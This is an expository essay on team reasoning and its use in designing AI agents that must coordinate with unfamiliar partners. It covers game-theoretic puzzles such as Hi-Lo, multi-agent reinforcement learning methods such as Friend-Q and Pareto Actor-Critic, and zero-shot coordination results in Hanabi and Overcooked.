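# Team reasoning as a design principle for AI agents that coordinate with unfamiliar partners

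## What team reasoning is, and what it would mean to build it into an agent

Team reasoning is a way of deciding what to do as a member of a group. A person who reasons this way asks "what should we do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and then does their part. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory separately from the 1990s on, as the philosopher Gold recounts in *Team Reasoning*. They started from some very simple cases of cooperation that game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, could not explain. Game theorists usually assume best-response reasoning, in which each player picks the action that does best given what they expect the others to do.

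The theory is about people, but designers of artificial agents have a related problem, because their agents increasingly work with partners they never trained with, such as another company's software or a member of the public. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search and rescue operation in which a human commander, autonomous drones and planning software built on language models may have to converge on one rendezvous point under time pressure. An agent in that position might do well to ask what "we" should do, but it might also be mistaken about whether it is part of a team or about what the others want.

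### The Hi-Lo game

Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 3 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Almost everyone sees immediately that both should choose High, but explaining why is hard.

Suppose a best-response reasoner believes the partner will choose High with probability *p*. High is then worth 3*p* on average and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is the better choice whenever *p* is above one quarter. But the player has no way to work out *p*. Knowing that the partner is rational does not help, because a rational partner who expects Low will choose Low. Both High-High and Low-Low are Nash equilibria, meaning combinations from which no player gains by changing alone. Each player can therefore conclude only "choose High if you expect the other to choose High". Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*,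 describe the result as an infinite regress.

People usually choose High in Hi-Lo games. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two such games, one where High paid ten times as much as Low and one where the ratio was only 10 to 9. In each game, 54 of the 56 chose High. The ratio made no difference, as one would expect if the students simply picked the best pair of actions, though other explanations fit too.

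One of those other explanations is that players make a crude guess. Someone who assumes that strangers choose at random will expect a payoff of 1.5 from High and 0.5 from Low, and so will choose High. Gold and Sugden accept that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality favour High in this way, but they find it unsatisfactory to explain such an obvious choice by a flaw in the players. An engineer may not mind that if the guess works, but it stops working in games only slightly less tidy than Hi-Lo, as an example with a robot will show.

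### The schema and its four premises

Team reasoning starts from the pairs of actions instead of from one player's options. There are four pairs in Hi-Lo, High-High is the best of them for the two players together, and so each should choose High. There is no "if" in the conclusion. Gold and Sugden write the argument out as a schema, a pattern of inference with its premises made explicit:

1. I am a member of the group.
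2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge in the group that every member wants the same objective maximised.
4. It is common knowledge in the group that one combination of actions, and no other, maximises that objective.

Therefore, I should do my part of that combination.

To identify with a group is to think of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

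The schema doesn't determine whether anyone should identify with a group. According to Gold, neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks means-end reasoning can settle this, because any goal it could appeal to already belongs to an agent, either the individual or the group. Bacharach treats group identification as a psychological process in which certain situations prompt people to see a problem as "ours". A machine has no such process unless someone builds it in, so whether an artificial agent identifies with a group is a design decision.

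All four premises may be close to true between old colleagues, but any of them can fail with a stranger. Two joint plans may tie for best, and the schema then yields no conclusion because it requires a unique maximum. A partner may accept every premise and still carry out its part badly, because the premises concern what members should choose, and inferring what they will do takes a further assumption. The partner may have a different idea of who belongs to the group or what the group is trying to achieve, or it may not think in terms of a group at all. To deal with that last possibility, Bacharach proposed circumspect team reasoning, which allows for the chance that some members are not reasoning as a team, while Sugden required assurance, which is good reason to believe that the others will do their part. Even where the premises are true, two strangers have had little chance to make them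 common knowledge. Often an agent can only watch its partner and try to infer the plan.

### Why a shared objective is not enough for a robot

The philosopher Raul Hakli has made the most direct case for bringing the theory into robotics. In his talk *Team Reasoning and Group Agency*, which uses the Hi-Lo payoffs above, Hakli (2016) observes that designers of robots and multi-agent systems increasingly rely on game theory. Because game theory gives no reason to prefer High to Low, robots built on it alone will not coordinate as people naturally do, for instance when one person hands an object to another.

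An obvious reply is to give the human and the robot the same objective. Hakli (2016), in *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning*, answers with the case of a person and a robot building a tower. One of them has to place the first brick while the other waits, and the person is closer to it. If each cares only about saving its own effort, both wait and there is no tower. So Hakli supposes that they agree on a single measure of how good each outcome is for the pair:

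| | Robot takes the brick | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Human takes the brick** | 0 | 4 |
| **Human waits** | 3 | 2 |

The two now want exactly the same thing, but best-response reasoning still doesn't determine what either should do, because it is better for each to wait if the other takes the brick and to take it if the other waits.

The crude guess from Hi-Lo doesn't help here either. If the human assumes that the robot chooses at random, taking the brick is worth 2 and waiting is worth 2.5, so the human waits. If the robot assumes the same about the human, taking is worth 1.5 and waiting is worth 3, so it waits too. If each reasons one step further and predicts that the other will wait, both reach for the brick and get 0, the worst outcome in the table. With team reasoning, the human takes the brick and the robot waits, because that combination gives 4, the best outcome in the table.

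Hakli draws a stronger conclusion from this, that an agent which reasons explicitly about intentions needs the concept of a *group's* intention. In one of his examples, two people have agreed to have lunch together tomorrow without saying where, and both prefer the same place. Each can reason from "we intend to have lunch together", "we will do so only if we both go to the same place" and "we prefer this place" to the conclusion that we will go there, and therefore that I will. On Hakli's view, the argument breaks down if the first premise is instead "you intend that we have lunch together, and so do I", which is roughly how the philosopher Michael Bratman builds joint action out of the intentions of individuals. Each person can then choose only where to go themselves, and there is no longer a "we" to choose between both meeting at one place and both meeting at another.

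Another philosopher, Kirk Ludwig, disagrees. He argues that if you and I both intend to maximise the group's payoff, and only High-High does that, then I have to choose High, so we don't need a group intention. Hakli accepts that an argument of this kind can work but calls it ordinary reasoning about a necessary means. It works only because the intention is specifically to maximise the payoff. People usually intend to do something like have lunch, rather than to maximise anything, and they pick a good way to do it from several.

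This seems a weaker reply for machines than for people, since a designer can write "maximise this quantity" into an agent's goal. Ludwig's version has a different problem for machines, which is that an agent that chooses High because the best outcome requires it has stopped considering the chance that the partner will choose Low. If it does consider that chance, it again needs a value for *p*. Whether or not the missing ingredient is called a group intention, the agent has to assume in some way that the partner will do its part, and that assumption is the risky step when the partner is a stranger.

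Hakli concludes that a robot that already represents its own intentions and those of other people would also have to represent "our intentions", both to act as a member of a group and to understand humans who are doing so. This does not require any extra agent to exist besides the human and the robot. The claim applies only to robots that reason explicitly about mental states, which many artificial agents do not do.

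### Three things a designer might build

Building team reasoning into an agent could mean programming the reasoning in explicitly, as Hakli's planning method does. The agent treats the group as one agent with its members' combined abilities, compares joint plans using an evaluation function that everyone shares, picks the best plan and works out its own part from it. The conditions are strict. The partners need a shared goal and a common way of ranking plans, they must be able to observe each other, and if two plans tie they generally have to communicate. Hakli only outlines the method and leaves testing its usefulness to later work. Others have made similar attempts. *Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (2021) proposes software agents with an explicit rule that when an action is optimal for a given role on the team, the agent in that role is expected to perform it. Noichl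 and Marx, in *Simulation of Group Agency*, simulated populations to compare team reasoners with classically rational agents.

A designer might instead want an agent that merely behaves as if it reasoned as a team. A policy is an agent's rule for acting on what it has observed, and a joint policy is a set of such rules, one for each agent. Training can produce a policy that chooses High without any internal representation of "we". There is a precedent for accepting this in the study of humans. Hakli says that team reasoning predicts human behaviour in coordination problems well, but that nobody knows whether team reasoning, or any explicit reasoning, produces that behaviour.

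In language models too, successful coordination does not establish that the agent used team reasoning. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had thirteen models play one-shot games without communication, and told each model that its counterpart was the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. Gemini 3.5 Flash still reached the best joint outcome, as a team reasoner would, in five of the seven types of two-player game they scored. The scores don't show whether it reasoned about "us", predicted the other copy's choice from its own, or repeated something common in its training data. More deliberation doesn't reliably improve coordination either. When Aharon and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of the model GPT-oss-120B, it coordinated no better, and its longer rationales often ended in picking the first item on a randomly ordered list. However,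 no option in their task had a higher payoff than the others, so the result is weak evidence about Hi-Lo.

The remaining possibility is an agent that predicts humans will use team reasoning but does not use it itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that if designers could predict accurately what people will do, an agent could coordinate with them by learning a best response to those predictions. This is easy in Hi-Lo. If people choose High 96 per cent of the time, as Bardsley's students did, High has an expected value of 2.88 and Low 0.04, so the agent chooses High without any team reasoning of its own. Predicting people in long, complicated tasks is much harder, and Hu and colleagues note that most research on predicting human behaviour deals with very simple games or single decisions.

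With an ordinary human partner, all three agents would choose High, and an observer could not tell them apart. They may behave differently if they know that their partner always chooses Low, perhaps because it is an older machine designed to do so. The agent with the schema written in can't draw a conclusion from it, because the schema's premises are false, so it needs another rule to fall back on. The predicting agent chooses Low and earns 1. The trained agent's choice depends on its training. If every partner it ever met chose High, it may well keep choosing High and earn nothing.

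### Kinds of unfamiliar partner

Researchers commonly train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. Self-play produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In cooperative tasks, however, the agents settle into specialised conventions that work between themselves but fail with anyone else, a problem Hu and colleagues set out to correct.

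Two research problems deal with the "anyone else". Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with partners met without any prior coordination, whatever method produced them. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed it as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). In a casual soccer match among strangers, for example, you did not choose your teammates and never practised with them, but you notice that one of them is fast and start treating that player as a striker. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define the problem: there is no prior coordination, the agent can respond to its teammates but cannot change how they work, and all of them have a common objective. Teammates may also have goals of their own, such as earning a bonus for scoring, or even entirely different rewards, as long as these do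 not conflict with the common task.

Zero-shot coordination is the narrower problem of designing a training method so that agents trained with it separately cooperate well when they first meet. Hu and colleagues give the example of driverless cars from different manufacturers, which meet every day in traffic situations none of them has seen before. The manufacturers cannot agree in advance on what each car will do in every such situation, but they could agree on how to train the cars. In the pure form of the problem, each car has a fixed policy and no time to learn about the other, but it can rely on the other having been trained with a method designed for the same purpose.

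Mirsky and colleagues class this as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which the teammates' behaviour comes from a reward that is identical for every agent. The two problems differ considerably for team reasoning. Manufacturers that adopt the same training method give their cars a substitute for some of the common knowledge in Gold and Sugden's premises, while the soccer player has to work out on the field whether the others see themselves as a team and what they are trying to do.

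## Training with a shared reward as a form of team reasoning

Most research on cooperative agents starts from a training method that gives every agent the same reward. If two warehouse robots both earn a point whenever they move a box together, neither can gain at the other's expense. Arguably, designers who train agents this way have been building team reasoners for years without calling them that. The agents share a single objective, and training produces a plan for the whole group in which each agent has a part.

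Some methods of training with a shared reward are a form of team reasoning. Others only produce agents that have the same goal but each choose the best response to what the others do. These agents can get stuck on a joint plan that is worse for all of them than another plan they have already discovered. A game with nine outcomes is enough to distinguish the two kinds of method.

### One reward, several agents

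The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) gives an example in which two devices send data over one communication channel. Each device knows whether it has a packet waiting, but not whether the other does. If both transmit at once, both transmissions fail. Each attempt carries a penalty, each success earns a reward, and the goal is to maximise the pair's total.

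In the general definition, which Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) use in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, there is a set of agents, a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions and observations for each agent, probabilities for how the state changes, and a single reward function. Each agent's policy turns its own history of observations and actions into its next action. The value of a joint policy π is the total reward it produces on average:

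J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. A joint policy is optimal if no other has a higher J.

Much of Gold and Sugden's schema has a counterpart in this model. The set of agents is the group, the reward function is the objective, and an optimal joint policy is the best combination, with each agent's own policy as its part. But the schema requires a unique best combination, and several joint policies may be optimal. The model also lacks the schema's premise that the members identify with the group. Its definition determines which joint policies are best but doesn't specify who chooses one.

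Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, define a team by its shared reward alone. Its members are selfless, meaning that each wants exactly what is best for the team, and the model is common knowledge among them. Pynadath and Tambe accept that this definition may look "bare-bones". Many theories include joint commitments and mutual beliefs in the definition of a team, but Pynadath and Tambe treat these as means by which a team performs better. Sugden, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, instead defines people as a team to the extent that they take themselves to be members of one, and taking oneself to be a member involves reasoning as a team. A set of best-response reasoners with one reward is therefore a team for Pynadath and Tambe, but not for Sugden.

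The minimal definition comes from economics. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams to study organisations whose members have the same interests but different information. They asked what rule each member should use to turn information into a decision. In the original theory, each member decides only once. Pynadath and Tambe added decisions over time, unreliable observations and messages between members. Marschak and Radner's problem is one for the organisation's designer, but a team reasoner faces much the same problem as a member, with no designer to assign the rules.

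### An imaginary planner

In theories of team reasoning, each member does the work of the missing designer. Gold and Sugden illustrate reasoning as a group with an open meeting, where someone announces each premise, everyone acknowledges it, and someone then announces the conclusion. In their account of Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner looks for the best protocol, which is a list with one action for every member, and then performs the action listed for them. Each member has to work out the list alone, because no planner hands out copies.

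Control engineers use a similar idea. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) imagine a coordinator that sees only the information all the controllers share. In the example of the two devices, the coordinator would know about past transmissions but not which device has a packet waiting now. It therefore gives each device a prescription, which is a rule for turning private information into an action, rather than a direct order to transmit. One device might get "transmit if you have a packet" and the other "stay silent".

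Nayyar and colleagues show why this helps with a small example. Two controllers both see a shared signal, and each also sees a private signal before choosing between two actions. Each signal has two possible values, so a controller can face four combinations of signals and has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. The pair therefore has 16 × 16 = 256 joint policies to compare. Once the coordinator has seen the shared signal, it only has to prescribe an action for each value of a controller's private signal. That leaves four prescriptions for each controller and 16 pairs. Checking the pairs for both values of the shared signal takes 32 evaluations instead of 256 and still finds the best joint policy.

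Nobody has to build the coordinator because, as Mahajan and Mannan point out, its calculations use only what every controller knows. Each controller can do them itself and follow its own prescription. This is very close to team reasoning, and it also handles members who know different things, which Gold and Sugden's simple schema leaves out. The controllers need the same model and the same record of shared information, and they must break ties in the same way when two sets of prescriptions tie for best. These conditions are demanding, but they are usually easy to meet in control engineering, because someone plans all the controllers' policies together before the system starts running.

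But exact planning is infeasible for many larger problems. Pynadath and Tambe show that finding the best joint policy for agents who can't communicate is in general NEXP-complete, which rules out any algorithm that is efficient in every case. So designers usually let the agents learn by trial and error, which again makes it unclear whether anyone is choosing for the group.

### Why the same reward is not enough

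Gold and Sugden's argument about payoffs applies directly to rewards. It begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. A designer who wanted a shared reward might give both players the average of the two payoffs. Each would then get 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 otherwise.

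The conflict of interest is gone, but the players now face a variant of Hi-Lo, which best-response reasoning can't settle. Gold and Sugden conclude that transforming the payoffs is not enough and that the unit of agency must also change, so that each player works out what the pair should do.

Mahajan and Mannan describe the same gap in control systems. If each controller's policy is a best response to the others' policies, the joint policy is *person-by-person optimal*, which corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. Such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint policy, even when all the controllers share the same reward.

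In the transformed Prisoner's Dilemma, learning agents would probably do well anyway. An agent whose partner acts at random gets 6.5 on average from cooperating and 5.5 from defecting, so both would soon lean towards cooperating. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, devised a game in which the early lean is in the wrong direction. They called it the climbing game. Both agents receive the number shown:

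| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents start without knowing the table. Those that Claus and Boutilier call independent learners ignore the partner and keep an estimate Q(a) of what each of their own actions is worth. After playing *a* and receiving reward *r*, an agent adjusts the estimate:

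Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest reward affects the estimate. The agents choose almost at random at first, then increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate.

If its partner acts at random, the row agent gets an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, from A, about −5.7 from B and about 1.7 from C. The column agent also does best with C, which gives it an average of about 3.7, so both drift towards C and receive 5. As long as the column agent stays there, the row agent can get 6 by switching to B, and eventually it does. The column agent can then get 7 by switching to B as well. Both then stay at B, because they would have to move to A together to get 11, and if only one of them tries A, the pair gets −30.

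Claus and Boutilier also tested agents with more information. These joint-action learners see what the partner does and learn the value of every combination of actions, yet they performed much like the independent learners. A joint-action learner counts how often the partner has played each action and picks whatever does best on average against those frequencies, so it uses its knowledge of the whole table to find a best response.

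Claus and Boutilier illustrate this with a second game, the penalty game. Two of its outcomes are worth 10, a safe one is worth 2, and agents that aim for different outcomes worth 10 are penalized. The larger the penalty, the more often joint-action learners settled for the safe outcome. By then both agents had learned the value of every outcome, so they had enough information to see that they could do better.

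Claus and Boutilier prove that, under suitable conditions on learning and exploration, both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. The difficulty is related to the one in Hi-Lo, where a best-response reasoner could not work out the probability that the partner would choose High. Learners can estimate such probabilities from experience, but the experience that sets their direction comes from a period when both were acting more or less at random.

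### Pooling information during training

Many newer methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents share information such as observations and actions during training, and afterwards each acts only on its own observations. In the widely used algorithm MAPPO, the agents share this information through a critic, a neural network that estimates future reward and helps train the agents' policies.

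Sharing information in this way doesn't have to involve a joint choice, though it may look like reasoning as a group. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) reports that MAPPO agents trained on the climbing game converged on an inferior combination of actions. MAPPO's critic estimates rewards based on partners' current behavior, which is almost random early in training, partly because designers add randomness to make agents explore. Each agent then learns to avoid actions that need a partner's cooperation, which gives the partner even less reason to try them.

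Another family of methods does search for the best joint action but may pick the wrong one. VDN and QMIX give each agent a score for each of its own actions, and raising one of those scores never lowers the estimated value of a combination. This makes the combination with the highest estimate easy to find, because it consists of each agent's top-scoring action. But in the climbing game, the row agent should prefer A to B if the column agent plays A, and B to A if the column agent plays B, which no fixed set of scores can express. A later method, QPLEX, relaxes the restriction. In Christianos and colleagues' tests, it found the joint action with the reward of 11, but it failed in a version with three agents.

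### Choosing as if the partner will do its part

Agents can avoid the trap by rating each action according to what it would achieve if the partner responded in the best possible way. For the row agent in the climbing game, this reverses the order:

| Row agent's action | Average reward with a random partner | Reward with the best-matching partner |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | −6.3 | 11 |
| **B** | −5.7 | 7 |
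| **C** | 1.7 | 5 |

Friend-Q, which Michael Littman proposed in 2001, works on this principle. Each agent keeps an estimate Q for every combination of actions in every state. Suppose that two agents take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, receive reward r and arrive in state s′. The first agent then makes this update:

Q(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a₁, a₂) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a₁′, a₂′) ]

The learning rate is α, and the maximum is over the next actions of *both* agents, so the agent values the future as if both will choose the best combination. When it acts, it assumes that its partner is aiming for the combination with the highest estimated value, and it does its own part.

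Friend-Q is very nearly Gold and Sugden's schema written as an algorithm, and both have trouble when outcomes tie for best. Christianos and colleagues found that Friend-Q agents reached the best outcome in the climbing game with two agents and with three. In the penalty game, two combinations tie for best, and the agents sometimes aimed for different ones and lost 100. The schema yields no conclusion when there is a tie, but Friend-Q still selects an action for each agent, and those actions may not belong to the same combination.

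Claus and Boutilier had already run into this problem with agents that rated each action by its best possible outcome. These optimistic agents did badly in the penalty game. They did much better when the optimistic value was weighted by the chance that the partner would play the matching action, and then reached one of the best outcomes every time. Giving equal weight to the optimistic value and the ordinary expected value also worked, and the agents lost less reward while learning. In both versions, the values of joint actions led the agents towards the good outcomes, and beliefs about the partner helped them settle on the same one. A little best-response reasoning was enough for team-like agents to break a tie, at least when they could play repeatedly.

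An agent can also be optimistic without considering joint actions. Lenient learners ignore many of the low rewards they receive early in training, because a partner that is still learning may have caused them. Hysteretic learners use a smaller learning rate when a result is disappointing than when it is good. In the climbing game, an agent that gives the −30s little enough weight and remembers the 11 will come to prefer A, as a Friend-Q agent does. However, it can't easily tell whether a low reward came from a partner's mistake or from a risky action.

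### Pareto Actor-Critic

Christianos and colleagues designed Pareto Actor-Critic to bring this optimism to larger problems. It applies to *no-conflict games*, in which the joint policies that are best for one agent are also best for all the others. Any game with a shared reward is of this kind. Write Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for the total reward that agent i can expect if it follows policy πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ. An ordinary learner improves πᵢ against the policies that the others have at the moment. Pareto Actor-Critic improves it against π⁺₋ᵢ, the policies of the others that would make Gᵢ as large as possible given πᵢ:

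πᵢ ∈ arg max Gᵢ(πᵢ, π⁺₋ᵢ)

This looks self-centred, since each agent imagines the others doing whatever is best for it. That is harmless in a no-conflict game, because the outcome that is best for one agent is also best for the others.

Christianos and colleagues illustrate the effect with a stag hunt. Two players get 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If one chooses A and the other B, the one who chose B gets 3 and the other gets nothing. With a partner who chooses at random, A is worth 2 on average and B is worth 2.5, so ordinary learners drift towards B and reinforce each other's caution. With a partner who always makes the choice that is best for the player, A is worth 4 and B is worth 3. Pareto Actor-Critic uses the values 4 and 3, whatever the partner is actually doing at that point in training.

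Of the methods that Christianos and colleagues compared, only Pareto Actor-Critic found a best outcome in the penalty game and in both versions of the climbing game. It also solved all 21 structurally different no-conflict games with two players and two actions. Two simpler learners did not reliably solve three of those games, all three of which resemble the stag hunt. Because 15 of the 21 games have only one equilibrium and leave little room for error, this gap is more informative than it sounds.

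In longer tasks, the optimism can lower scores early in training. In one task, two agents on an 8 × 8 grid had to push a boulder together, and an agent that tried to push it alone received a small penalty. Pareto Actor-Critic finished with the highest score but scored below zero for the first half of training, apparently because the agents kept attempting joint pushes that did not yet succeed. In another task, two agents had to pick up food at the same moment, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.6 for a failed attempt. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and an approximation of it scored significantly above zero, the score a pair can get by leaving the food alone.

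The method assumes that partners will do their part, but it worked better with regular evidence of what they were doing. Designers can have the critic learn from the rewards that agents actually receive over the next N steps before it falls back on the assumption of perfect partners. With N = 1, the critic overestimated what the agents would earn in the food task, and the agents did much worse than with N = 2, 5 or 10.

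The method also needs more computation as teams grow, because it compares joint actions. Ten agents with four moves each have about a million combinations at every step. The approximation reduces this computation by considering agents in pairs, but it missed the best outcome in the climbing game with three agents. Christianos and colleagues think this is because the reward depends on all three agents' actions at once.

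### Where the reasoning takes place

A team reasoner, by definition, looks for the group's best combination of actions. Independent learners don't do this. Joint-action learners and MAPPO agents don't either, however much information they have, because they respond to what the partner has been doing. Friend-Q agents and controllers that carry out the fictitious coordinator's calculation fit the definition. Lenient learners may arrive at the same actions without comparing combinations, so at most they behave like team reasoners.

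Pareto Actor-Critic fits the definition only during training, when its critic compares joint actions. The designer then deploys a policy that turns observations into actions. An agent trained this way on the climbing game plays A without working out what would be best for the pair. A Friend-Q agent still looks for the best combination of actions each time it acts, but it always assumes that its partner is doing the same.

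Suppose either agent meets a partner that always plays B. The agent plays A, and the pair gets −30 every time. The independent learners learned to play B in their training run, so one of them would get 7 with the same partner. The agent whose training came closer to team reasoning does far worse because the partner isn't following the plan that made A the right choice.

Solving equilibrium selection in training doesn't prevent such mismatches, since J measures how well policies do with the partners they trained with. Wolski and colleagues note that standard methods still tend to produce arbitrary conventions that fail with unfamiliar partners. During training, the designer makes several of the schema's premises true by deciding which agents belong to the team and giving them all the same reward. A stranger's designer may have had a different team or reward in mind, and a fixed policy trained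 this way has no step for finding that out.

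## When several joint plans are equally good

Gold and Sugden's schema does not determine which plan to follow when two joint plans tie for best. In the same situation, a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the agents until they settle on one of the plans. Which plan they settle on may depend only on the random numbers the training run started from, so agents from another run of the same program may settle on a different one.

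### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The players share no labels for the levers, so nothing distinguishes the nine from each other.

Suppose two agents train together and begin by pulling levers at random. Each of the nine levers with a reward of 1 is worth 0.1 on average, because the partner pulls it one time in ten, and the tenth lever is worth 0.09. Soon one agent happens to favour one lever slightly. If it pulls lever four 11 per cent of the time, that lever is worth 0.11 to its partner, and the other eight are worth a little under 0.1. The partner starts to pull lever four more often, which raises its value to the first agent, and eventually both pull it every time and earn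 the maximum reward of 1.

Another pair going through the same process may settle on lever seven. If an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other, they match only if both pairs settled on the same lever. That happens one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 on average.

Two strangers would earn 0.9 if they both pulled the tenth lever, the only one they can pick out from the description of the game. Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary self-play would never choose it, because two agents that train together can do better. Their own method, Other-Play, does choose it. Optimistic agents have the same trouble here as in the penalty game, because they value the other nine levers equally at 1 and still have to pick one.

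### Self-play and cross-play scores

Researchers measure the problem by comparing two scores. Let A and B be joint policies from two separate training runs of a two-player task. A₁ is the policy that run A produced for the first player and A₂ the one it produced for the second. J(A₁, B₂) is the average total reward when A₁ and B₂ play together. The self-play score of run A is

SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

and the cross-play score of the two runs is

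XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

The second formula averages two pairings because the players may have different roles. With several runs, researchers average SP over the runs and XP over pairs of different runs, and take the difference:

gap = average SP − average XP

In the lever game the gap is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. A small gap is a good sign only if the scores are also high, since agents that never do anything useful have no gap.

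Cross-play is easier to run than a test with real strangers but less demanding, because the partner comes from the same program and differs only in its random seed. Wolski and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing details of the program, such as how the learning rate falls during training. They used Other-Play in Yokai, a game recently proposed as a test of coordination between strangers. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version of the program and 4.85 with partners from a different version. The small difference is reassuring, but the experiment covers only one game and one training method.

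### How a hint acquires a private meaning

Few tasks involve choosing among identical levers, but many let one agent send a signal to another, and several codes may work equally well. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-round game of this kind. In each round, one agent sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter from A to D. The other agent guesses the number, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Either agent can opt out of a round for 0 points.

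There are 24 ways to match four letters to four numbers, and all work equally well. Two codes picked at random agree on one of the four numbers on average. A receiver that relies on its own code with a stranger therefore loses half a point per round, or 8 points over the game, and would do better to opt out every time. A pair that shares a code gains 16. The receiver could learn the stranger's code, since it finds out the true number after each round, but self-play with a single partner offers little reward for learning to do so.

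The card game Hanabi has similar codes on a larger scale. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints, which can only point out which of a player's cards have a certain colour or number.

Suppose an agent early in training happens to hint "blue" a little more often when its partner's fourth card is useless. The partner then does slightly better by discarding its fourth card after a blue hint, so it learns to do that. This gives the first agent a reason to hint blue whenever the fourth card is useless, which makes discarding an even better response. By the end of training, "blue" means "discard your fourth card" only to these two agents. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning has 120 equally good versions,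 one for each ordering of the five colours.

Real agents have learned codes like this. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes one agent that used colour hints to indicate that its partner's fourth card could probably be discarded, and another that used different colours to indicate which card to play. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card". Another agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card", and a team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card.

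In an early study, *The Hanabi Challenge*, the ten best agents of one type each scored 20 or more with themselves in the two-player game. Their scores fell sharply with one another, and some agents scored close to zero with every unfamiliar partner. A year later, a stronger type of agent that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, though those runs differed in network architecture as well as in random seed. Hu and colleagues also used an existing self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. They had selected that agent for its cross-play score, so its results probably understate the problem.

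Separate runs can stay with different codes even if one is slightly better. Once two agents have adapted to a code, switching to a better one requires both to change at once, just as agents stuck at B in the climbing game had to move to A together.

Agents given standard training still score much lower with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they trained with. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports results from OvercookedV2, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook and deliver dishes together. In the layout tested, only one agent can see the recipe, and the other has to infer it from its partner's actions. Agents scored 167.6 in self-play, with their training partners, and 104.2 in cross-play, with agents from separate training runs.

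### Failures that have nothing to do with conventions

A low cross-play score doesn't prove that two agents have clashing conventions. As Ni and colleagues explain, self-play trains an agent for the situations that it and its training partner create. An unfamiliar partner creates other situations, and the agent may not know what to do in them even if their plans don't conflict.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates the two problems with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob can always work out the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Agents trained by self-play still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who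 pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then examined the original Overcooked, a popular test in which both agents can see the whole kitchen. They started training episodes from situations that had come up in games between agents from different runs. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so separate runs could not develop a common convention. In one layout with two separated work areas, the cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, compared with about 200 in self-play. In a larger layout it rose from 59 to 140, still 44 below self-play. Much of the apparent coordination problem in Overcooked was therefore a lack of experience with unusual situations.

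The same remedy helped much less in OvercookedV2, which Gessler and colleagues designed to give agents something to communicate. In one layout, an agent that sees the recipe can press a button to reveal it to its partner, but pressing the button loses points. Agents trained by self-play avoided this penalty by using private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers, and some pairs kept delivering the wrong dish. With the extra starting situations, the score with strangers was still −17.

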